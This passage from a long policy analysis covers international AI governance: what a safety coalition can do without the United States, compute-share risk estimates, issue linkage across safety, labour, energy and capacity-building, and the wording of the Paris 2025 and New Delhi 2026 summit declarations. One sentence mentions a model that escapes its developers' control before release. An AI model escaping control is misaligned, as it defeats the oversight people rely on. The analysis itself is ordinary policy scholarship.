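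A coalition therefore needs the United States, China and any other state whose developers reach the same level to contain their models, whether or not they sign the agreement. The United States has its own reasons to stop rivals from stealing its best models, and the UN panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful ones, so the coalition could rely on those motives for some time. The usual remedy for a weak link is money and expertise, which might help a poor country with badly protected data centres but would not change the behaviour of a rich country that simply disagrees.

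Safety research comes closest to the third case, because everyone can use the best published method, whoever paid for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project, arguing that governments and companies may otherwise underfund safety research because it is a public good. One willing group with enough money could solve that problem for everyone, including the refusing power.

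But the proposed project would need exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, and the proposal expected the US and UK governments to help lead it. Without the United States, access to models may be the hardest to replace. According to the UN panel, outsiders can use some of the most promising methods on a closed model only if its developer lets them examine its internal workings. A US company could still allow this voluntarily.

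A better method also helps only once developers adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it asks for stronger incentives and accountability. One group can discover a method, but the protection it provides grows with each developer that uses it.

Technical standards fall outside Hirshleifer's three cases. If governments agree on a format for incident reports, each wants to use the one the others use. Barrett calls such situations coordination games and notes that states can sustain these agreements without an enforcer. A coalition can start with such standards at little risk, though a rival American format could split adoption between the two formats.

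### How much of the risk a coalition can reach

For measures whose benefits add up across countries, a rough calculation shows how much risk reduction is lost when a major power refuses. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk it covers, and risk is proportional to computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. Total risk would then fall by half the share of computing power covered.

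Total risk falls by 5% if every country except the United States and China applies the safeguard, by 12.5% if China joins them, and by 50% if the United States joins as well. US participation accounts for 37.5 of those 50 percentage points.

Stricter rules among the willing states cannot make up the difference. Even a perfect safeguard in every country outside the United States and China would cut total risk by only 10%. A weak American safeguard that cut US risk by 7% would reduce total risk slightly more than halving the risk in all those other countries would.

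Negotiators can use this to judge how much to concede for a US signature. A safeguard that every country applies has to cut risk by only 12.5% to match one that halves it everywhere except the United States. Weakening a draft considerably can therefore be worthwhile if it brings the United States in. But a declaration that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't reduce risk, even if every country signs it.

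These shares are uncertain. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same 75% and 15% in data up to March 2025. They estimate that their public sources cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they consider the country shares reliable because they checked them against other data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's computing power.

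Epoch AI also has newer shares based on customs records and domestic production. It estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Shares can also be based on the number of models instead of computing power. The UN panel reports that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The table repeats the calculation with each set of shares.

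| Who applies the safeguard | Large clusters, 2025 | Chips since 2022 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the United States and China | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| All except the United States | 12.5% | 14% | 22% |
| All except China | 42.5% | 45% | 34% |
| Every country | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The willing states achieve little in all three columns if both the United States and China stay out. China's importance varies much more across the columns. A coalition with China but without the United States gets almost half of the full effect when measured by number of models, but only a quarter when measured by computing power. Neither measure is clearly better, because counting models gives a modest system the same weight as the world's most capable one.

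Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but this is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes training compute as a first filter for models that may be risky, and reports that most proposals for AI treaties use it this way. The same proposals acknowledge that their compute thresholds will need regular revision, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As such methods spread, more of the danger will come from countries with a small share of the world's chips, which makes the coalition's own safeguards more valuable than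 the calculation implies.

Much of the world's AI computing power also has little to do with frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of it probably goes to users other than frontier labs. A data centre used to recommend videos counts towards the shares above but may create almost none of the risks that a frontier safeguard addresses.

A system's location doesn't show who controls it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five US companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. US export controls generally permit such renting, according to Epoch AI. A coalition member may therefore host data centres that belong to an American company and serve a Chinese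 customer. The member has legal authority over the building, but that authority may not extend to the models customers train there.

The calculation also leaves out the refusing power's own safeguards. Tanner and colleagues report that a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The US testing centre has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models. If these arrangements already reduce some of the risk, US membership would add less than 37.5 points. But companies could move risky work out of the coalition's territory to avoid its rules, which would make an agreement without the United States less effective than the table suggests.

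Perhaps the largest omission is that even a government with little computing power can set rules for the American models sold in its market. If enough large markets did the same, a developer might find it cheaper to test every model than to make separate versions for different markets. The coalition's safeguards would then cover far more than 10% of the risk from models in public use. They would still not cover a model that someone steals from a laboratory, or one that escapes its developers' control before release.

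## Choosing the agenda: safety, labour, environment and inclusion together or apart

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and some will sign a safety agreement only if they get something else in return. A coalition therefore has to decide whether the same agreement should also cover jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. Each added subject can persuade some governments to join but lead others to stay out.

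### What each subject would ask of states

A safety agreement built on testing and incident reports would put most of the burden on developers and the countries that host them. Rich countries that import their AI would gain most, since they depend on models they cannot inspect. Developing countries would also gain some protection, but they might wait longer for new models and would need trained officials to investigate incidents.

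Worker protection could require employers to consult staff before using AI to hire, monitor or dismiss people, and governments to pay to retrain those who lose their jobs. Most of the costs and benefits stay inside each country. France can retrain French workers whatever Brazil does, so the case for a shared rule is weaker than for testing. It is stronger where governments fear that employers will move work to countries with looser rules, or where jobs disappear in one country while the profits go to a developer in another. Existing proposals are modest. CFG, one of the organisations that advised the UN on its 2026 dialogue, asked for common audit methods that cover labour and a reporting line to the International Labour Organization. The OECD (2026) already publishes data on jobs and AI incidents, which negotiators could use as a starting point.

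Energy reporting would require data-centre operators to publish how much electricity and water they use. Measuring this costs little, but operators and their governments fear the public reaction to the figures, such as demands for limits on new sites. The United States has the most to lose because it has the most data centres, but poorer countries that hope to attract some may worry as well. Tanner and colleagues write that at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went much further than reporting and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. A negotiator who wants only the figures should keep that demand out of the draft.

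Inclusion, which diplomats usually call capacity-building, costs rich countries money. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists what it covers: access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it, along with open-source software, open data and open models. Poorer countries and the companies that sell them chips and cloud services would gain. Guterres told governments in September 2025 that he had submitted a report on ways to finance this, according to Morung Express' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance launched at United Nations*. GSA (2026), a submission from a civil society alliance, supports a Global Fund on AI and a way to track the money. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) goes further, proposing "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm. The phrase comes from environmental law and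 means that every state has duties but richer states have heavier ones.

### What governments and other groups asked for in 2026

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In these submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) adds that over half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share.

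The design of the questionnaire limits what a negotiator can conclude from this. CCIA (2026), the submission of a US-based technology trade association, shows that respondents could choose up to four of seven themes. If the UN ranked the themes by counting those choices, the ranking shows which themes were popular, but a government could choose both safety and capacity-building without saying which it would give up for the other. Labour and the environment were not separate themes and had to fit under "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications", so the results don't show whether they matter less to governments than safety does.

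Respondents could also choose the same theme for opposite reasons. CCIA chose safety, but it wanted rules based on voluntary standards and a dialogue that did not seek "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". Many of the civil society groups that chose safety presumably wanted something stricter.

Governments' statements in Geneva are better evidence of their positions, and they broadly fit the ranking. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares them. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, spoke jointly with China and did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. China's ambassador wanted governments to focus on capacity-building, with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's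 *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also said countries should be free to choose AI products without being coerced to take sides, which was probably a reference to the United States.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

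EJIL: Talk! concludes that access to AI is the one recurring theme that could produce real commitments. This is plausible, since China and the United States already offer developing countries help with AI, though as rivals. But a commitment on access alone would do nothing about dangerous models. The blocs are also less uniform than their joint statements suggest. Panama and Sierra Leone, both members of the Group of 77, asked the Security Council for global rules in 2025.

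### How linking subjects can produce an agreement

Issue linkage means joining separate subjects in one bargain, so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. It has a bad reputation because strong states often use it as a threat. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War.

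Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases of issue linkage, a country used its power in one area to get its way in another. They used the economic theory of exchange to describe linkage that benefits both sides. In AI negotiations, if one government cares most about safety and another about computing access, each can give way on the subject it cares about less, and both end up better off than if they had negotiated the subjects separately and reached no agreement on either.

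Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, put more weight on knowledge, arguing that governments redefine what counts as a single issue as they learn more and their aims change. AI may already be an example. The UN's scientific panel treats the ability to govern AI as part of the gap between rich and poor countries, which makes safety testing and capacity-building seem less separate than they did at the Bletchley Park summit.

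The negotiation scholar James Sebenius studied how adding or removing issues and parties affects negotiations. A new issue can make an agreement possible, but it can also give one side more leverage or destroy an agreement that was within reach. Adding or removing parties can have the same effects. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) count Sebenius, along with Tollison and Willett, as the pioneers of research on issue linkage, and note that they also stressed how each addition makes the talks more burdensome.

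A three-party example shows all of these effects. A is a group of rich countries that import AI, B is a group of developing states, and H is the refusing power. The numbers are each party's gains or losses from a package, and a party accepts only if its total is above zero.

| Package | A | B | H | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | +5 | −1 | +1 | B |
| Capacity fund, costs shared by A and H | −2 | +5 | −2 | A and H |
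| Energy reporting | +1 | −1 | −3 | B and H |
| Testing and the shared fund | +3 | +4 | −1 | H |
| Testing and a fund that A pays for | +1 | +4 | +1 | Nobody |
| Testing, a fund that A pays for, and energy reporting | +2 | +3 | −2 | H |

No single subject is acceptable to all three parties. A and B accept testing and the fund together, because A's gain from testing makes up for its loss on the fund, and B's gain from the fund makes up for its loss on testing. H still refuses, only because of its share of the cost. If A pays the whole cost of 4, H keeps its small gain from testing and all three accept.

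The three parties gain 6 in total from testing and the fund, whoever pays. Adding energy reporting gives A another 1 but loses the others 4 between them, which cuts the total to 3. A and B could still pay H to accept the larger package, but the three would gain less overall than from the smaller one. It would be better for A to require energy reporting from data centres on its own territory and leave it out of the agreement.

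A also doesn't need to offer so much. B loses 1 on testing and would gain 5 from the full fund, so a fund slightly over a fifth of that size would be enough to win it over, and A would lose just over 0.8 by providing it. A would still gain overall with a fund almost a quarter larger than the original. The two can bargain over any size in between, so B has good reason to exaggerate how much safety testing would hurt it.

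H's gain of 1 from testing is probably the least reliable number in the table. The United States declined to sign the Paris Call on AI safety, so the true figure may be negative. If it were −1, H would refuse even if A paid for the fund, but the package would still be worth 4 in total, which leaves something to offer H. The fund could, for example, let recipients spend its money on American chips and cloud services, which would fit US export policy. China and many of the recipients would object if the money could buy only American products, but US companies would probably win much of the business in an open competition.

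A also has to plan for H's absence. Suppose that testing is worth only 2 to A without H, because H's developers are outside the agreement. A would lose 2 if it paid for the full fund, but with a fund two fifths of the size, A would gain 0.4 and B would gain 1. The coalition could therefore start with a small fund and specify in the text that it will grow if H joins.

These sums hold only if governments are willing to make concessions on one subject in return for gains on another. A government that treats a subject as a matter of principle will refuse any package that contains it, as the US administration might with climate.

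### How hosts and chairs shape the outcome

In the example, whether the same three parties agree depends on which package someone proposes. At AI summits, the host usually does the proposing. Britain put frontier AI on the agenda at Bletchley Park and got a text about it. India wanted "demonstrable impact", according to IAPS, and organised panels on how to spread AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. Several heads of AI companies told the New Delhi summit that human-level AI or better could be only years away, but the declaration left frontier AI out.

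Hosts also have their own interests. The Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges at the summit, an announcement that would not have suited a meeting about catastrophic risk. A coalition that wants a safety agreement should probably care more about who hosts the talks than about the first draft.

The General Assembly listed safe and trustworthy AI first among the seven themes of the UN dialogue. The dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then grouped the themes into four clusters and put opportunities first, the gap between countries second and safety third. Aneja and Gupta criticise this order because it assumes that more access to AI is always good. They call the technology "brittle and risky" and argue that someone should ask who profits from its spread.

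UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw governments and other participants converge:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of a system.
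- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Testing and incident reporting are not on this list, even though most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The order of the agenda may have contributed to the omission, but so did the participants. Co-chairs seeking common ground among nearly 170 states will find little agreement on frontier models, whatever they discuss first.

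The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the dialogue's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which would give them more influence than their predecessors had. According to the United Nations' *Save the Date*, the meeting will be held back-to-back with a UN forum on technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. Many delegates will presumably attend both, and they are likely to be development specialists. A government that wants testing on the agenda should talk to the new co-chairs well before May.

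Child protection may be the easiest safety subject to start with. The Center on International Cooperation notes that it stood out among the themes in the UN co-chairs' summary. Tanner and colleagues report that leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, adopted a declaration on it in June 2026, with commitments to build safety into AI systems from the design stage. Rules to protect children from chatbots would give governments practice in agreeing on tests, though they would not contain a dangerous frontier model.

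### Bargains that linkage helped and bargains it overloaded

For a long time, the evidence that linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement was mostly anecdotal. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on European alliance negotiations that failed as well as those that succeeded, and compared similar cases. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer to add economic cooperation to a military alliance raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. But alliance talks usually involved a handful of states and one added subject, so the result is much stronger evidence for adding a fund to a safety agreement among a few governments than for a four-subject agreement among 190.

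Linkage can also change domestic politics. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied US negotiations with Japan and the EU over farm trade, where farmers usually block any opening of the market. When negotiators dealt with agriculture and other goods together, exporters in other industries had a reason to oppose the farmers. Davis argues that this works better inside an institution, which makes the link more credible.

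Including labour in an AI agreement may do more to win domestic support than to attract foreign signatures. A trade union that has no opinion on frontier testing might support a treaty that also protects its members, though this is not guaranteed. Lee studied the US practice of linking trade with the environment and found that groups with ties abroad tended to support the link, while those without such ties tended to oppose it.

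The closest precedent for the package in the table is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In 1990, its parties agreed to create a fund through which industrialised countries would pay developing countries' costs of giving up harmful chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. The fund paid for what the treaty required, so the rich countries could see what their money bought.

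The Law of the Sea negotiations, which covered fishing, navigation, pollution and seabed mining together, are the usual warning against large packages. Kikugawa counts 27 years before governments reached agreement, with a treaty in 1982 and an amendment in 1994, but still calls the process remarkably successful. Sebenius blamed the delay on four choices, quoted in the blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011): nearly universal participation, decisions by consensus where possible, a comprehensive agenda, and a single convention as a package deal. The UN dialogue on AI already has nearly universal participation and a comprehensive agenda.

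Haas thought that governments had packaged the issues too early. He wrote that the issues had little in common except that they were "situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) disagrees. Coastal states were claiming more and more of the sea, and other states feared that even a limited right to mine or fish would grow into a territorial claim. On this view, the talks took a long time because nobody could safely settle one of these rights without settling the rest.

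The blog post makes the stronger argument, and its reasoning gives AI negotiators a useful criterion. Two subjects belong together if governments cannot settle one without the other. Testing and capacity-building partly meet this criterion, because a country with no trained testers cannot run tests or investigate incidents. Energy reporting has a weaker link to safety. Electricity use can reveal where developers train large models, but a US government that dislikes outside inspection would be unlikely to see that as an advantage. Retraining workers has almost no link to testing models.

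The Law of the Sea also shows that one unacceptable subject can keep a major power out of a treaty. The United States refused to sign in 1982, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. The 1994 amendment rewrote those rules, and the Clinton administration decided to abide by the treaty's terms. But the United States has never ratified it, as David and Digeser point out in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*. Seabed mining played the same role as energy reporting in the example, and rewriting the rules twelve years later brought only part of the benefit of leaving the subject out.

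The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 is a more ambiguous case. Governments hoped for a comprehensive deal and got a three-page accord without binding duties to cut emissions. Stephan and Vogler (2015) report that many observers saw it as little more than the lowest common denominator. But the large emitters disagreed about the emission cuts, so a narrower agenda might not have saved the talks. One lasting part of the accord was rich countries' promise to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, a level they reached two years late. Developing countries will remember this when someone offers them an AI fund, and they may ask for the money before they sign.

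### The case for a narrow agreement and the case against it

Supporters of a narrow safety agreement can argue that each added subject gives governments another reason to refuse. Suppose that each of three blocs has an 80% chance of finding any one subject acceptable, that these chances are independent, and that no bloc will trade one subject for another. All three would then accept an agreement on safety testing alone about half the time, but a package of four subjects only about 7% of the time. Adding subjects helps only if governments are willing to trade one for another, so negotiators should find out whether they are before adding any.

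A narrow agreement is also quicker to reach, and its duties can be more exact because fewer governments have to accept them. Several generations of frontier models could appear in even a tenth of the time that the Law of the Sea took. The climate policy paper *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* supports a comprehensive and binding agreement as the final goal but argues that governments should work towards it in steps. For AI, testing would be a sensible first step, because an untested model could cause harm before the later steps are taken.

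The main objection to an agreement on testing alone is that most governments put capacity-building first, and such an agreement would bring many of them burdens and little benefit. ITU says that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. A safety agreement drafted by ten rich countries would continue that pattern. Critics could call it an attempt to keep other countries from catching up, and China's rival organisation would readily repeat the charge.

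Wider membership would probably do little to contain frontier models, since only a few countries build them. But a coalition without the United States relies on market rules and incident reports, and both work better with each large country that joins. India, Brazil and Indonesia have hundreds of millions of potential users between them. If they joined, an American developer would find it much harder to ignore the coalition's tests. Legitimacy therefore has practical value even to a government that cares only about catastrophic risk.

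The Center on International Cooperation notes that inclusiveness makes a universal process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. A coalition can reduce this problem by inviting every country to join without giving every country a say over the first draft.

The best agenda probably combines testing, incident reporting and a capacity fund in one agreement. If the fund were left for later, a developing country that had accepted testing in return for a promise of money would have no leverage over the donors. EU governments, which trade favours constantly, seem to support proposals mainly for what they gain within the same agreement, and much less for promises about other agreements.

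The fund could first pay to train testers and set up offices that investigate incidents. This would partly answer Aneja and Gupta's complaint about access for its own sake, and it would give donors better incident data. It would not satisfy governments that want to build AI industries, so the fund would also have to provide some computing access. Rich countries may find it easier to give time on their own computers than to send cash.

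Energy and labour would then go into separate texts, which members could join or ignore. Some governments and many civil society groups will rightly see this as a demotion. The coalition can offer them a review after two or three years, when it will know whether the refusing power has joined. If that power has not joined, its objection to energy reporting will no longer be a reason to leave the subject out, although B's objection still will be.

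## Wording a joint declaration: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

A coalition that has chosen its agenda still has to find words that governments will sign. Two summit texts show how much the wording can matter. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Neither text creates legal duties.

### The reasons for refusing in Paris

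The British government explained its refusal publicly in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

Not everyone believed Britain's stated reasons for not signing. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. According to heise's *AI summit in Paris*, some reports said that London saw little point in a declaration without the United States and did not want to oppose Washington. The prime minister's office denied this, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*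 quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US".

The United States declined to give its reasons, as Law Gazette noted. The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice President Vance's speech at the summit. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, quotes him on excessive regulation, "ideological bias" and governments that stop adults from reading what those governments consider misinformation. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. These reports are second-hand, but they are specific enough to check against the text the United States accepted a year later.

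### The two texts, subject by subject

The phrases below come from the full texts published by the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Labour | "working conditions and social dialogue" | "skilling and reskilling" |
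| Environment | "sustainable for people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Inclusion | "narrow the inequalities" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Sovereignty | "coordination in international governance" | "respecting national sovereignty" |

The New Delhi Declaration cut back safety more than any other topic in the Paris statement. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" and says only that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. In Paris, governments had praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They had also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. Vance's remarks about misinformation fit this line of the Paris statement best, and the New Delhi Declaration has no equivalent.

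On labour, the Paris signatories wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. They also mentioned social dialogue, the usual term for talks between employers, unions and governments. The New Delhi text covers training to prepare workers for an "AI driven economy" but does not address how that economy would affect their pay or conditions.

Environmental concerns carried over better from Paris to New Delhi. Governments in New Delhi acknowledged AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and argued for efficiency on the grounds that affordable systems widen access and speed up local innovation. They left out the observatory on AI's energy use, involving the International Energy Agency, that the Paris signatories had welcomed. A government that still wants energy reporting could base its case on the word "efficient", since showing that a data centre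 is efficient requires measuring what it uses.

The New Delhi declaration gives more space to inclusion than the Paris one, but the meaning of inclusion changed. The Paris signatories wanted to help developing countries build capacity and listed human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity among the questions to consider. The New Delhi signatories wanted "all countries" to be able to develop and use AI, and their text mentions none of those three questions. It also omits "avoiding market concentration", a Paris aim that would have worried the largest American companies. The word "inclusive" is missing too, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the text as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development".

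The change on sovereignty is probably the most important for the United States. "Governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris participants also "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel. By signing, the United States would therefore have supported a UN process that Kratsios later criticised by name. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN.

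The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains none of the terms that reportedly bothered it in Paris. This makes the reports of its objections more believable. It does not prove that India removed the terms to please Washington, because the declaration follows the seven themes India had chosen for its own summit.

### Four devices that make a text easier to sign

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi Declaration and once in the Paris statement. The declaration imposes no legal duties, so the word has no legal effect, but a suspicious government can quote it at home. The drafters also placed it in lists that governments could read differently. One sentence recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". An American official can cite the voluntary measures, while a European official, whose AI rules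 are compulsory, can cite the policy frameworks.

"Respecting national sovereignty" works in a similar way. In New Delhi, it qualifies a promise to "foster shared understanding", which could hardly threaten anyone's sovereignty, so the phrase did no harm. It would be riskier if it qualified a real duty. If governments promised to report serious AI incidents "while respecting national sovereignty", any of them could withhold a report and claim that the text allowed it. A drafter who needs the phrase should keep it in the preamble.

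The third device is to note an initiative instead of adopting it. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) defines both terms as expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but diplomats know the UN convention. The signatories "take note of" seven items, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without endorsing the charter. The warmest wording was on energy, where governments recognised that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems.

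The fourth device is the side initiative, which lets willing governments go further without needing the others to agree. The Paris summit produced a coalition on the environmental effects of AI, whose 91 partners included ten countries and 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Britain joined this coalition and backed a statement on cybersecurity while declining the main text. Nine countries, including Kenya, Germany and India, founded a platform for public-interest AI, according to a footnote to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

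Drafters can also move a disputed passage into a separate paper. Four days before the Paris summit ended, the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still included the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, the signatories only took note of discussions in international forums. Two officials, Singh and Verdier, published the mapping in their own names in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. A working group of 29 states, along with companies and civil society groups, had spent seven months on it. Whoever asked for the change, it allowed the mapping to be published without any government having to endorse it.

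India settled its wording earlier. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text apart from small corrections. So the United States did not win the voluntary language at the summit, though it may have asked for it before 10 February. US officials had probably read the text well before Kratsios rejected global governance on 20 February, and they seem to have seen no contradiction between the text and his position. The EU read the text the opposite way. The European Commission's press release that day, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), linked the endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance".

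### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

India published the declaration on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he was trying to "maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Since the wording was already fixed, India probably used the extra day to collect signatures.

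Reports differ on the number of endorsers because some count organisations as countries and because more governments joined after the summit. The first total was 88, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's later list adds Colombia and has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

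Of the 58 countries on the first official Paris list, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Another 39 endorsed only the second text, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Seven Paris signatories did not endorse it, among them South Africa, Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay, and neither did the African Union Commission. Their reasons are unknown, and some may not have sent a delegation. As a result, a declaration about access to AI lacks the endorsement of two of Africa's largest economies.

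### The law of the least ambitious programme

The political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme" for negotiations in which every party has to agree. If the talks fail, each government goes back to deciding for itself. The government that wants the least therefore loses little by refusing, and the others have to settle for what it will accept. As Hovi and Sprinz put it in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, collaboration "tends to be restricted by the least enthusiastic party".

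The law describes what a host gives up by insisting on one particular signature, and Paris shows that a host can choose not to insist. France did not need everyone to agree, so it published its statement without the United States. India wanted as many signatories as possible and ended up with a text that the United States could accept, so the New Delhi Declaration seems to fit the law.

Another limit Hovi and Sprinz list is that the alternative to a new agreement is often an existing one, not a return to separate decisions. This applies weakly to AI summits. If the New Delhi talks had failed, governments that had endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul texts could still have quoted them to one another. A coalition that likes an earlier text therefore has less to lose by rejecting a worse one.

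The British position is harder to explain. Under the law, a government that wants more should still accept a weak text, because it is better than nothing. Britain refused the Paris statement, saying it was too weak on governance and national security, but a year later endorsed a New Delhi text that mentions neither. Either Britain's position changed or the reasons it gave were incomplete. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attributes the refusal to alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits that reading, but two decisions are not much evidence. A negotiator should at least be careful about rewriting a draft to meet a refusing government's public objections.

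### The trade-off between breadth and depth

Many scholars believe that an agreement can have many members or require a lot of them, but not both. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom supplied much of the argument for this view in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They defined the depth of an agreement as how much it changes what states would have done without it. They warned that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little. In one of their examples, the members of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean reached consensus by dropping any serious limit on dumping.

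Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on an assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose three governments would accept testing duties of at most 8, 6 and 2 units. A common standard for all three can be no higher than 2, for a total of 6. Without the third government, the other two could agree on 6 each, for a total of 12. But if each government sets its own level, the total is 16, and including the reluctant government doesn't reduce the others' commitments.

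This suggests a better way to include the United States than weakening every sentence. Governments could agree on one short text and attach a schedule in which each lists the tests it will require. But a government willing to accept a cost of 8 might do less if its developers could move to the country that accepted only 2. And for containing dangerous models, the lowest entry matters much more than the total, because the weakest effort determines the outcome.

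Others question whether depth is a single quantity. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma "too simple and probably misleading" because agreements can be deep in some ways and shallow in others. A declaration could, for example, be voluntary and still name the tests, the deadline and the office that receives the results. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups face the trade-off in their first trade agreement but not in follow-up ones. AI summits have not followed that pattern so far. Each has had a new host and some new participants, and the wording has been negotiated afresh instead of building on the previous text.

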